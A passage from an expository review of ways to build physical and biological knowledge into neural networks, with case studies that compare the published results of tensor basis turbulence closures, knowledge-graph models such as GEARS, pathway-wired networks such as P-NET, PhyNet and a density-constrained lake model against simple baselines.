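| b | (0.1, −0.1; −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1) |

The invariants are the same in both columns, so the coefficients are too. With the original axes, 43% of the fluctuation energy (0.1 + 1/3) is in the x direction and 23% is in the y direction. With the turned axes, these figures swap. In both descriptions 43% of the energy lies along the flow, so nothing physical has changed. A network that received the raw entries of S would not be guaranteed to give the same physical result for both sets of axes.

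### Nine flows and four closures

Ling and colleagues used nine flows that each had both a RANS solution and a much more detailed simulation. The RANS solutions supplied the inputs, and the detailed simulations supplied the correct anisotropy. They trained the network on six flows: a square duct, a plane channel, two jets entering a crossflow at different angles, a square cylinder, and a channel that narrows and widens. They tuned it on the flow around a cube mounted on a wall. They then tested it on a duct at a lower Reynolds number (the ratio of a flow's inertia to its viscosity) and on a wavy wall, a shape absent from training.

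The comparison included two conventional closures and an ordinary network that received the nine distinct entries of S and R. The table gives the root-mean-square error in b.

| Closure | Duct | Wavy wall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear eddy viscosity | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic eddy viscosity | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary network | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Tensor basis network | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Only the comparison between the two networks shows the effect of built-in symmetry, because both conventional closures already rotate with the axes. The linear model keeps only the T⁽¹⁾ term of the sum, and the quadratic model adds products of two tensors. The tensor basis network's error was 60% lower than the ordinary network's on the duct, but almost the same on the wavy wall.

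The experiment doesn't show that symmetry alone caused the improvement. The ordinary network also differed in size, with ten layers of ten units, and wasn't given precomputed products of S and R to combine. Ling and colleagues don't describe any training on rotated copies of the data, so it is unclear whether data augmentation would have worked as well.

Ling and colleagues then put the predicted anisotropy back into a RANS solver. In the duct, the linear model predicted no corner vortices, and the quadratic model made them much too weak. The tensor basis network made them too strong and added false ones near the centre. Over the wavy wall, it was the only one of the three closures to predict separation, though over too small a region. To see how well a perfect prediction of the anisotropy would do, they also inserted the true values, which reproduced the separated region correctly and slightly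 overstated the vortices.

### Channels, flat plates and jets

Standard closures fail on flows through ducts and over wavy walls, so a learned closure has much to improve there. Engineers also need it to be no worse on the flows that standard closures handle well. The most important of these is flow along a wall, where the average velocity follows a known curve called the law of the wall. The velocity rises in proportion to the distance from the wall very close to the surface, and with the logarithm of that distance further out. Predictions of drag depend on this curve, and designers calibrate standard closures to reproduce it.

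In *Incorporating basic RANS calibrations in existing machine-learned turbulence modeling*, Li, Bin and colleagues (2023) trained three learned closures on channel flow and on the shear layer between two streams. The tensor basis network made predictions worse. A random forest that corrects the stress improved predictions on the training flows but made them worse elsewhere. The third method, field inversion, finds the correction to a standard model that makes the solver match the data, then trains a network to predict that correction. It was mostly harmless outside its training set. Li and colleagues suggest that learned closures fail to generalise because training overwrites the basic calibrations. They tested the methods broadly as first published and warn that later versions may behave differently.

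NASA organised a wider test for a symposium in July 2022 (Rumsey and Coleman, 2022, *NASA Symposium on Turbulence Modeling*). Each participant had to apply a single model to a flat plate, a channel, a round jet, a wall-mounted hump and an airfoil. Seven submitted results. One entry was a tensor basis network from Sandia National Laboratories, designed to learn only the discrepancy from a standard model (Parish, Ching and colleagues, 2022, *A data-driven turbulence modeling framework for the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes equations*).

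Most entries reproduced the law of the wall on the flat plate and in the channel. Only two predicted approximately where the jet's central velocity starts to fall, and a few of the velocity curves had unphysical kinks. Behind the hump, the flow should reattach at about 1.1 hump lengths, but standard models predict 1.2 to 1.3. Five entries improved on that, while two entries predicted reattachment much too early. The results already differed on the flat stretch ahead of the hump. For the airfoil at its steepest angle, a standard model predicted that the flow would separate 62% of the way along the upper surface. The entries' predictions ranged from 26% to no separation.

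Rumsey (2022) wrote in *Collaborative Testing Challenge Plots of Collective Results* that "everyone had difficulties", and described the test as a learning exercise, not a competition. Entries that did best on one flow often did worse on others. Rumsey and Coleman concluded that machine learning had so far given RANS users nothing usable. They also cite their earlier work with Wang, in which learned models gave irregular or even nonsensical results when applied far from their training flows. Their summary mostly groups the entries together, so it is evidence about learned closures in general and doesn't isolate the effect of the tensor basis.

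### Equal gradients, different turbulence

Pope's formula is exact for a stress that depends only on the velocity gradient at the same point, but in real turbulence the stress also depends on the upstream and surrounding flow. For example, eddies that formed ahead of a hump are still present behind it. A closure that receives only the local gradient can't represent these effects, even if its output rotates correctly with the coordinate axes.

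If the speed of the example flow is 2s·y, the five invariants are 2s², −2s², 0, 0 and −2s⁴, so the network in effect receives only the number s. Channels, boundary layers and the mixing layers between two streams all consist mainly of this kind of shear, and the network has to predict the same anisotropy wherever s is the same. A talk at the NASA symposium showed that boundary layers and mixing layers need different values of the same model coefficient, so a network trained on both would have to fit a compromise between them.

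Some later designs give the network more information. In *Data-driven approach for modeling Reynolds stress tensor with invariance preservation* (2023), adding the gradient of the turbulent energy to the inputs improved the predicted stress and velocity but required many more variables. *Non-local, frame-independent data-driven turbulence modeling by using deep neural networks* argues that local closures suit only turbulence in equilibrium with the average flow, and proposes a network that also uses information from the area around each point. *Structure tensor Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes turbulence models with equivariant neural networks* (2025) uses structure tensors, which describe the shape of the eddies as well as their strength.

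Some evidence suggests that non-local information helps closures on new shapes. *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) trained closures on the flow around five blunt shapes and tested them on a sixth. On an unseen circular cylinder, a local closure had an error of 0.447 in pressure and 0.616 in turbulent energy. A closure with a learned length scale, which brings in information from the surrounding flow, had errors of 0.257 and 0.295. The flows around all six shapes had the same Reynolds number.

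### From a good stress to a bad velocity

An accurate Reynolds stress doesn't guarantee an accurate velocity. In *RANS Equations with Explicit Data-Driven Reynolds Stress Closure Can Be Ill-Conditioned* (2018), Wu, Xiao and colleagues took the Reynolds stress of a channel flow from highly accurate simulations, inserted it into the RANS equations and solved for the velocity. At the lowest Reynolds number, a stress error of at most 0.43% gave a velocity error of at most 0.36%. At the highest Reynolds number, the stress error was still at most 0.41%, but the velocity error averaged 22% and reached 35%.

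The reason is that the slope of the velocity curve depends on a small difference between large numbers. In a channel, the pressure drop fixes the total shear stress at each height. Turbulence accounts for most of it, and the rest is viscous stress, which is proportional to the slope. Suppose the total is 100, with 99 from turbulence and 1 from viscosity. An error of 0.5% in the turbulent part is about 0.5, so the viscous part comes out as about 0.5 or 1.5 and the slope is wrong by half. As the Reynolds number rises, the viscous share shrinks and the error in the slope grows.

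An eddy-viscosity model avoids this problem because it makes the turbulent stress proportional to the slope that the solver is computing. If turbulence adds 99 times the ordinary viscosity, the slope is 100/(1 + 99) = 1, and an error of 0.5% in the 99 changes the slope by only 0.5%. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach for Augmenting Turbulence Models* (2018) applies the same approach to learned closures. It trains one model for the part of the stress proportional to the strain, which the solver can treat as a viscosity, and another for the rest.

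Another approach is to train the network through the solver, so that the loss measures error in the velocity rather than in the stress. *Ensemble Kalman method for learning turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2022) does this with a tensor basis network. The method draws many sets of weights, solves the RANS equations with each, and shifts the weights towards those that produce velocities matching a few measurements.

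Dehtyriov and colleagues could not make this work with their own training method. When the initial coefficients were close to zero, the turbulent viscosity vanished and the solver diverged. Starting the network from the linear eddy-viscosity model allowed training to begin, but it soon reached weights that made the solver unstable. They point out that the tensor basis contains no physics beyond its symmetry, so it can represent a stress that acts as a negative viscosity as easily as a realistic one.

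### Building in more than symmetry

Dehtyriov and colleagues propose an alternative, DARSM, that builds in much more structure. It starts from an algebraic formula for the Reynolds stress, which physicists derived from the stress's transport equations. The network receives local invariants and adjusts only the seven empirical coefficients in the formula and its accompanying equations. The table compares the squared velocity errors of DARSM and other closures, multiplied by 1,000, on unseen duct flows and on flow over a series of hills.

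| Closure | Trained through the solver | Ducts | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algebraic model | no network | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Tensor basis network | no | 609 | 222 |
| DARSM's network, trained offline | no | solver diverged | 15.8 |
| Network that adds a free force term | yes | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| DARSM | yes | 3.6 | 1.2 |

DARSM and the force-term network used the same training method and network design. Both were trained on only two duct flows, so the hills, where the flow separates, were new to them. Training through the solver was enough to beat the standard model on other ducts, but only DARSM generalised to the hills. The offline version of DARSM shows that the formula alone was not enough either.

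The figures for the tensor basis network understate how well the original design performs. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 80 on the ducts means a velocity error about nine times as large. Dehtyriov and colleagues also trained their version on inputs from detailed simulations but ran it on less accurate inputs from a RANS solver, and they attribute much of the failure to this mismatch. Ling and colleagues had trained on RANS inputs from the start. The baseline is also stronger than the linear model that Ling and colleagues beat, and the training data came from only two ducts, whereas Ling and colleagues used six different flows.

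On the shortest hill, DARSM's error was 3.0, against 1.7 for the standard model. Its formula assumes that the turbulence adapts quickly to the local strain, so it also has trouble where the turbulence depends on the flow's history. Nobody has yet tested it on jets, airfoils or three-dimensional flows.

Other researchers limit where a correction applies. *Data-Driven RANS Closures Using a Relative Importance Term Analysis Based Classifier* (2025) uses a classifier to apply corrections selectively in separated flow, where standard models make their largest errors. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026) divides the work among several specialised networks. Some participants in the NASA symposium questioned whether a universal model is necessary, since many engineers already use specialised models for particular classes of flow.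 Philippe Spalart, who co-developed one of the most widely used standard closures, disagreed. Industrial flows usually combine several kinds of behaviour in one solution, so a specialised model will be used in conditions it was not made for.

For years researchers had no common test for settling such disputes. *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced one, made up of four hill flows, three ducts and the NASA hump. As of March 2026 it had three entries, with average velocity errors of 6.0%, 6.2% and 7.8%. The leading team cites a method that keeps Pope's tensor sum but replaces the neural network with short formulas that a program evolves by trial and selection. The leaderboard gives no score for a standard closure, so these errors don't show how much learning improves on one. Entrants may also train on other hills and ducts from the same families, and the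 test includes no flat plate, plane channel or jet. A model could therefore rank first and still make predictions worse for flows that standard closures already predict well.

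## Knowledge graphs in image recognition and gene experiments

Pope's formula for turbulent stress is exact under its assumptions, but much of what people know is a collection of separate facts with gaps and mistakes. A knowledge graph stores such facts as edges between nodes, like "dog is an animal" or "protein A binds protein B". A designer can feed the graph to a network as an extra input, or use it to decide which parts of the network connect. Unlike built-in rotation symmetry, neither use guarantees a true property of the output, so the theory of correct constraints is little help in predicting how much data a graph should save.

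### Searching a graph of everyday objects

Marino, Salakhutdinov and Gupta (2016), in *The More You Know*, used a knowledge graph to help a network list what appears in a photograph. The task covered 316 concepts, including objects like "fork" and attributes like "grassy". They built the graph from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs in which people have labelled objects, attributes and relations. A relation such as "person wears jeans" became an edge if it occurred at least 200 times in the training images. A second version of the graph added facts about categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

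Existing graph neural networks updated every node for every image, which took over a minute per image on a graph of 2,000 nodes. The Graph Search Neural Network visits only part of the graph:

1. An object detector scores 80 common kinds of object. Each kind that scores above 0.5 activates its node, and the node's neighbours become active too.
2. Information passes along the edges, so that every active node updates a list of ten numbers using those of its neighbours.
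3. An importance network scores the active nodes. The program takes the five best that it has not yet expanded and adds their neighbours. In training, the target score is 1 for a concept that is in the image, 0.3 for its neighbours and 0.09 for nodes two steps away.
4. After three time steps, each active node outputs five numbers. These fill fixed places in a vector of 316 × 5 = 1,580 numbers, with zeros for every node that the search did not reach.
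5. A final layer combines this vector with the 80 detector scores and 4,096 image features from an ordinary convolutional network, and gives each concept a score.

If the detector finds a person, for example, the "wears" edge makes jeans more likely. The graph had no edge between "bus" and "windshield", and the network recognised the windshield in a photograph of a bus no better than a network without a graph did.

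Marino and colleagues tested the method on Visual Genome and on COCO, a standard image collection with 80 categories. The table gives mean average precision, a score that reaches 100 when the network ranks every correct label above every wrong one.

| Inputs to the final layer | Visual Genome | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 30.6 | 69.9 |
| Image features and detector scores | 31.4 | 73.9 |
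| The same, with the Visual Genome graph | 32.8 | 77.6 |
| The same, with the Visual Genome and WordNet graph | 33.0 | 75.7 |

The graph networks also receive the detector scores, so the second row is the right baseline. The better graph scored 1.6 points above that baseline on Visual Genome and 3.6 above it on COCO. Marino and colleagues suggest that the graph helped less on Visual Genome because its training labels already contain much of the same information. The larger graph did worse than the smaller one on COCO, possibly because the smaller one was cleaner and more relevant.

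Marino and colleagues also varied the number of Visual Genome training images from about 80,000 down to 500. The graph networks performed best at every size down to 2,000 images, but at 1,000 and 500 all the methods performed equally. This is the opposite of what one would hope, since built-in knowledge should help most when data are scarce. They attribute it to many categories having too few examples for any method to learn. The graph also helps only if the network can learn, from the same few images, how to pass information along the edges and use the result. They did not test a scrambled graph, so some of the gain may come from the extra trainable weights.

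Large vision-language models have since removed much of the need for such a graph in image recognition. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text and can recognise a category from its name alone, without a separate detector. Captions often mention people wearing jeans or forks on tables, so a model can learn these associations from them. Myne and colleagues describe foundation models, the large pretrained models that include CLIP, as "an almost exactly opposing paradigm" to built-in knowledge. The experiments on the Graph Search Neural Network used a much older image network, so they cannot show whether a graph would still help a model like CLIP.

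### GEARS and the genes nobody has switched off

Biology has no comparable supply of captions for the effects of genes. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is called the gene's expression. In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene off, or turn it up, and measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. A model trained on some perturbations can predict anything about an untested gene only if it has information relating that gene to the tested ones.

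Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, took this information from two graphs. Their model, GEARS, gives each gene two trainable vectors, one for how the gene responds to perturbations and one for the effects of perturbing it.

The first graph links genes whose expression rises and falls together in the training data, on the assumption that such genes respond alike. The second links each gene to those with the most similar functions in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do, on the assumption that perturbing genes with similar functions has similar effects. The similarity of two genes is the number of catalogue terms they share, divided by the number that apply to at least one of them. If one gene has four terms, another has three and they share two, the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4.

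A graph neural network then mixes each gene's vectors with those of its neighbours, so even genes that were never perturbed in the training experiments have perturbation vectors that carry information from related genes that were. For a pair of perturbed genes, GEARS adds the two perturbation vectors. It combines the sum with every gene's response vector to compute the expected change in expression, then adds this change to the expression of an unperturbed cell.

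Roohani and colleagues tested GEARS on two large experiments with 1,543 and 1,092 single-gene perturbations. They compared it with an earlier neural network, a model that spread effects linearly along an inferred network of genes, and a model that always predicted no change, but not with one that always predicted the average effect of the training perturbations. For genes held out of training, GEARS's squared error on the 20 genes whose expression changed most was 30 to 50% lower than that of the alternatives. For pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training, the improvement was 53%. GEARS did worse on genes with few connections in the graph.

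### Simple baselines catch up

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) made stronger comparisons in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested GEARS, one other deep-learning model and five foundation models pretrained on single-cell measurements.

Their first task used an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. The baseline added the effects of the two single perturbations on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's expression on that scale is normally 5, and one perturbation raises it to 6 and another to 7, the baseline predicts 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 for both together. Every deep-learning model had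 a substantially larger error than this baseline, which needs no data on pairs.

This baseline cannot predict interactions, where two perturbations together have a larger or smaller effect than their separate effects suggest. Interactions made up about 4% of the measurements (5,035 of 124,000), and predicting them is a main reason for using a more complex model. But none of the models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change.

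The second task was the one for which GEARS needs its function graph: predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in training. Across three data sets and 368 test perturbations, no deep-learning model consistently beat the average of the training perturbations, or a linear model of the form

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of expression values, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G holds ten numbers describing each measured gene, P holds ten numbers describing each perturbation, and b holds the average expression of each gene. Once G and P are fixed, only W, a table of 100 weights, has to be fitted.

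This form let Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues test the knowledge in GEARS separately from its neural network. They turned the Gene Ontology annotations that GEARS uses into a P for the linear model, which then predicted as well as GEARS or better with only 100 weights. Measurements of the effects of perturbing genes were more useful than annotations of their functions. The only approach that consistently beat all the others used a P computed from a separate set of perturbation experiments, which for two of the three data sets used a different type of cell.

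The researchers asked the developers of the tested models to check the code, which makes a faulty set-up less likely, but they used only four data sets. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a study from the drug company Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models.

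### How to score a prediction

Part of the dispute is about how to score the models. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and true changes in expression, relative to unperturbed cells. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can raise this score by predicting the effects that all perturbations have in common. Many perturbations put cells under stress or stop them dividing, whichever gene is involved. In one data set, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unperturbed cells.

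Suppose perturbation A changes three genes by (5, 1, 0) and perturbation B changes them by (5, 0, 1). If a model predicts the average, (5, 0.5, 0.5), for both, its prediction has a correlation of 0.98 with each true change, although it doesn't distinguish between them. If we subtract the average before scoring, the true changes become (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and the prediction becomes (0, 0, 0) for both.

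On ten data sets, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that predicting the average of the training perturbations gave a higher correlation with the measured effects than GEARS and two other models did, for every set of unseen single genes. For pairs in which both genes were new, a similar baseline beat GEARS by 11%. Part of the baselines' success reflects a lenient score, but the complex models also did poorly under stricter scoring, which showed that predicting unseen perturbations is harder than the usual scores suggest. Some models still partly recovered the effects for groups of genes with related functions.

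Other researchers have looked for scores on which pretrained models do better, and have found some in several recent benchmarks. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing the score based on the intended use.

The largest comparison so far, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026), evaluated 13 methods, including GEARS, on 25 data sets with 24 scores. The correlation between predicted and true expression exceeded 0.95 on most data sets and barely distinguished the methods. Perturbations with small effects looked easiest on this score, because the cells hardly differed from unperturbed ones, but they looked hardest on scores based on the change in expression. The model PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes change, both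 for unseen single genes and for combinations, but no method transferred reliably to new cell types.

### A graph without a neural network

If GEARS can't reliably beat an average, the problem could be the graph or the way GEARS uses it. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford, 2026) tests the graph almost by itself, using a method with no trainable weights. The method predicts the effect of switching off a gene by averaging the measured effects of switching off its neighbours in the graph. If switching off each of three neighbours changed another gene's expression by 2, 1 and 0, the predicted change is 1.

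On four cell types, this average beat GEARS and every other model in the comparison except TxPert, a newer graph neural network that draws on several knowledge graphs. For 60% of genes, it came close to the limit set by experimental noise, which Fawkes and colleagues estimated by using half of an experiment's cells to predict the other half. Most of the remaining shortfall involved genes whose removal has little effect. Fawkes and colleagues then trained a language model to add and remove neighbours, rewarding it for better predictions, and predictions from the edited neighbourhoods were as good as TxPert's.

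So the graph contains useful knowledge about unseen genes, but GEARS's neural network made poor use of it. The graphs in this test were also richer than a catalogue of gene functions, as they included STRING, a database of protein interactions, and two graphs derived from earlier perturbation experiments.

The choice of graph matters in neural networks too. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared several graphs in the same model. Graphs built from co-expression covered only about 5,000 genes and did worse than curated graphs covering 18,200. Among the curated graphs, adding the Gene Ontology to STRING tripled the number of edges but made the predictions worse, as with WordNet on COCO.

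### Shuffling the graph

Two studies of how cells respond to perturbations and drugs used scrambled controls to test whether a gain came from the facts in the graph or from the added model components.

In *Control-Anchored Residual Flow Matching Conditioned on Gene Geometry for Virtual Cell Perturbation* (2026), the model describes each gene by coordinates that encode its biological relations. The correlation between predicted and true changes was 0.145 without a graph, 0.439 with the coordinates shuffled among the genes, and 0.815 with the correct coordinates. The correct biology mattered, but shuffled coordinates produced 44% of the full gain over the graph-free model. Someone who compared only the graph-free model and the one with correct coordinates would have attributed the whole gain to the graph.

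Comparing a model only with a shuffled-graph version can also overstate the value of the graph's facts. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a model of drug responses whose score fell from 0.708 to 0.537 when its graph's edges were shuffled, which was worse than simple networks with no graph. A graph neural network combines each node's information with that of its neighbours, so a wrong graph mixes irrelevant information with useful information. The gain over a network without a graph is then a better measure of how much the facts help.

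### P-NET and random wiring

Biological knowledge can also determine which nodes in a network are connected. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, P-NET, which was designed to tell advanced, treatment-resistant prostate cancers from primary ones. Its input lists a tumour's mutations and the genes it has gained or lost. The first layer has a node for each gene. Later layers have nodes for 3,007 biological pathways (groups of genes that work together on some process), with the more specific pathways in earlier layers and the more general ones in later layers. A gene or pathway connects to a pathway in the next layer only if Reactome, a pathway database, lists it as part of that pathway.

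On data from 1,013 tumours, P-NET outperformed a densely connected network with the same number of weights. The difference was statistically significant for training sets of up to 500 tumours but not for larger ones, as one would expect if P-NET's wiring reduced the amount of training data it needed. P-NET's connections follow biology, but it also has very few of them per node, and either difference from a dense network could explain the result.

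Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, separated the two. They took 15 published models that use pathways and replaced the biological connections with random ones, keeping the number of connections per node the same. They ran each version on 20 random splits of the data. None did significantly better than its random counterpart, and three did significantly worse, though by small margins. The table shows five of the models, including those three. Higher is better on every measure.

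| Model | Task | Measure | Pathway wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Advanced or primary prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Sensitivity to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

A tie of this kind means that the particular connections did not improve the predictions. Any advantage over a dense network must then come from something both versions share, most likely the small number of connections, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training examples. In two of five models, a different number of connections from the one biology prescribes worked significantly better.

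A tie does not show that the pathways are wrong or irrelevant to cancer. The databases cover only some genes and describe pathways as fixed, although they change with the state of the cell. The task may also not require pathway information. If extra copies of one gene are a strong sign of advanced cancer, a network can use that sign whichever pathway node the gene is connected to. This may be why wiring matters less here than in perturbation experiments. P-NET receives data on every gene for every patient, whereas a model that predicts the effect of an untested gene has little information besides the graph.

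For P-NET itself, the evidence conflicts. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (*Reusability report*, 2023) also scrambled its connections without changing their number, and performance dropped significantly. They trained each version 30 times from different starting weights, but always on the same split of patients, with 102 in the test set. Caranzano and colleagues used a different split for each run, and P-NET's score varied by about 0.02 between splits, more than the gap between the two kinds of wiring. An advantage on one set of patients may therefore not carry over to others. The two studies also used different measures of performance.

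In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, a later model also gave mixed results. Random connections increased its squared error for most of the test scores it predicted, but altering the biological wiring slightly reduced the mean absolute error for some of those scores.

In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025), P-NET's developers Miller, Roman and colleagues found that small samples and rare mutations severely limit biologically informed networks. On mutations the tumour had acquired, P-NET beat a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. On harmful inherited mutations, of which a patient has fewer than one on average, the random forest did better, and P-NET failed to fit even its training data.

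Designers also choose pathway wiring because each node has a biological name, which should make the network easier to interpret. Caranzano and colleagues also tested this claim with their randomly wired control. Of the 100 inputs that mattered most to DeepKEGG, 21 had known links to tumours with real pathway wiring and 20 with random wiring.

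## Drag forces and lake temperatures: giving hidden variables a physical meaning

Each node in P-NET is named after a gene or pathway, but training does not force its value to match the activity of that gene or pathway. A stricter design requires a layer inside the network to represent specific physical quantities, such as pressure, density or the water stored in a river basin. Known equations or inequalities relate these quantities, and later layers compute the output from them. The designer must therefore know something about the steps between input and output. When the knowledge concerns only the output, Cui and colleagues recommend adding a loss term instead.

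### Four named quantities in a machining model

Electrochemical micro-machining makes tiny holes in metal by dissolving it with a pulsed electric current. Lu, Rajora and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-Embedded Machine Learning*, built a network that predicts the inner and outer diameters of a hole from the voltage V, the pulse length p and the speed f at which the tool advances. The four units of its first layer stand for physical quantities. Lu and colleagues took a published equation for each one and approximated it by a linear formula:

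- current density = C₁·V
- gap between tool and metal = C₂ + C₃·V + C₄·f + C₅·p
- share of gas in the liquid = C₆ + C₇·f + C₈·V
- rate of metal removal = C₉ + C₁₀·f + C₁₁·p

The physics determines which inputs reach which unit, and training sets the eleven coefficients. A second layer of two ordinary units connects these units to the diameters. Over five splits of the data, the network's percentage error was 2 to 16% lower than that of ordinary networks with one to four hidden units.

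The physics probably did not cause this improvement. Each second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of the four quantities, which are themselves weighted sums of V, f and p, so its input is also a weighted sum of V, f and p. An ordinary network with two hidden units can form any such sum directly, which means the two networks can represent the same functions. The 3 to 11% advantage that Lu and colleagues report over that ordinary network must therefore come from how training searched for the weights, or from chance. They also used test error to choose the size of the second layer, and presented the best of several physical models.

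### PhyNet and the drag on a particle

Many industrial processes involve solid particles suspended in a moving fluid. The drag on each particle depends on how its neighbours deflect the flow. A simulation that resolves the flow around every particle can handle a few thousand particles at most, even with hundreds of processors. Simulations that need less computation treat particles as points and usually give each one the average drag for its flow conditions.

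Muralidhar, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *PhyNet*, trained a network on the detailed simulations to predict the drag on individual particles. It receives the positions of the 15 nearest neighbours, the Reynolds number and the fraction of the volume that the particles fill. The computation follows the physical chain of causes:

1. Shared layers combine the inputs.
2. One branch estimates the pressure at ten points around the particle, and another estimates the fluid's velocity there.
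3. Further layers turn these estimates into the part of the drag due to pressure and the part due to shear, the friction of fluid sliding past the surface.
4. An output layer combines the two parts into the total drag.

In physics, the total is the sum of the two parts. PhyNet's output layer has trainable weights, so the architecture fixes the order of the steps but doesn't require the output to equal that sum.

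The simulation supplies true values for all the intermediate quantities, and the loss includes a term for each. Another term penalises differences between the average predicted pressure and velocity in each flow condition and the simulated averages. The table gives the mean error in drag, relative to the average drag in the same condition, when 55% of the particles were used for training. The second column comes from an extended version of the study, *Physics Guided Deep Learning for Drag Force Prediction in Dense Fluid-Particulate Systems* (2020), which used more particles and sampled the pressure and velocity at 100 points.

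| Model | 5,824 particles | 7,260 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Random forest | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary network | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts pressure | 15.7% | 15.0% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts velocity | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| PhyNet | 12.6% | 12.1% |

PhyNet's error was 25% lower than the ordinary network's in the first study and 13% lower in the second. Its advantage shrank as the training set grew. With 85% of the particles used for training, the ordinary network had the lower error in the first study and almost matched PhyNet in the second.

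These test particles came from the same arrangement as the training particles, so a test particle's neighbours could have been in the training set. In a harder test, Muralidhar and colleagues trained on one arrangement and tested on two others. Most of PhyNet's advantage disappeared. Its error was 18.9%, against 19.7% for the ordinary network, and the two were level at about 23% when they received only five neighbours instead of 15. Muralidhar and colleagues call this extrapolation, but the Reynolds numbers and particle fractions were the same as in training, so it only tests the networks on new samples.

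### Density that cannot decrease with depth

PhyNet's hidden quantities have labels but no hard constraint. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, added a hard constraint to a network that predicts a lake's temperature at every depth. Denser water sinks, so water at any depth must be at least as dense as the water above it. A known formula gives water's density from its temperature. The density is 998.2 kg/m³ at 20 °C, 999.1 at 15 °C, 999.7 at 10 °C and 1000.0 at 4 °C, where water is densest.

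The model is a recurrent network, which works through a sequence and carries a memory from each step to the next. Here the sequence runs from the surface to the bottom. At each depth d, the network computes a number r_d from its memory and from inputs such as the weather of the past week. It then updates the density Z:

δ_d = max(0, r_d)

Z_d = Z_{d−1} + δ_d

Suppose the surface density is 998.2 and the network computes r = 0.9, −0.4 and 0.6 for the next three depths. The increments δ are 0.9, 0 and 0.6, so the densities are 998.2, 999.1, 999.1 and 999.7, which correspond to about 20, 15, 15 and 10 °C. Without the maximum, the third density would be 998.7, with lighter water under heavier water. No setting of the weights can produce a negative increment, so Z cannot decrease with depth.

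This guarantee covers the density inside the network but not the output temperature. A density below the maximum corresponds to two temperatures. For example, water has nearly the same density at 0 °C and at about 8 °C. Daw and colleagues therefore could not reverse the formula to get the temperature. Instead, they trained a few layers to convert Z to a temperature using the other inputs as well, and these layers can make mistakes. Each temperature gives only one density, so they used the formula to turn every measured temperature into a density label for training.

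They tested the network on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, with 35,213 measurements, and on Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia, with 7,588. They trained it on the first four years of data and tested it on the later years. They compared it with two baselines, an ordinary recurrent network of similar size and one with a soft constraint, a loss term that penalised predictions of denser water above lighter water. All three networks also received the temperatures predicted by a conventional physics-based lake model.

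To estimate uncertainty, Daw and colleagues made 100 predictions for each case, switching off a random selection of units each time. The table gives the root-mean-square error and the share of neighbouring depths with an inversion, where lighter water lies below heavier water. The networks were trained on 40% of the available training data.

| Lake and network | Error, single predictions | Error, average of 100 | Inversions, single predictions | Inversions, average of 100 |
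|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota, ordinary | 2.25 °C | 1.63 °C | 32% | 10% |
| Mendota, soft constraint | 2.30 °C | 1.62 °C | 34% | 12% |
| Mendota, density layer | 2.09 °C | 1.63 °C | 1% | 0% |
| Falling Creek, ordinary | 2.96 °C | 2.27 °C | 28% | 7% |
| Falling Creek, soft constraint | 2.84 °C | 2.12 °C | 27% | 8% |
| Falling Creek, density layer | 2.19 °C | 1.88 °C | 0% | 0% |

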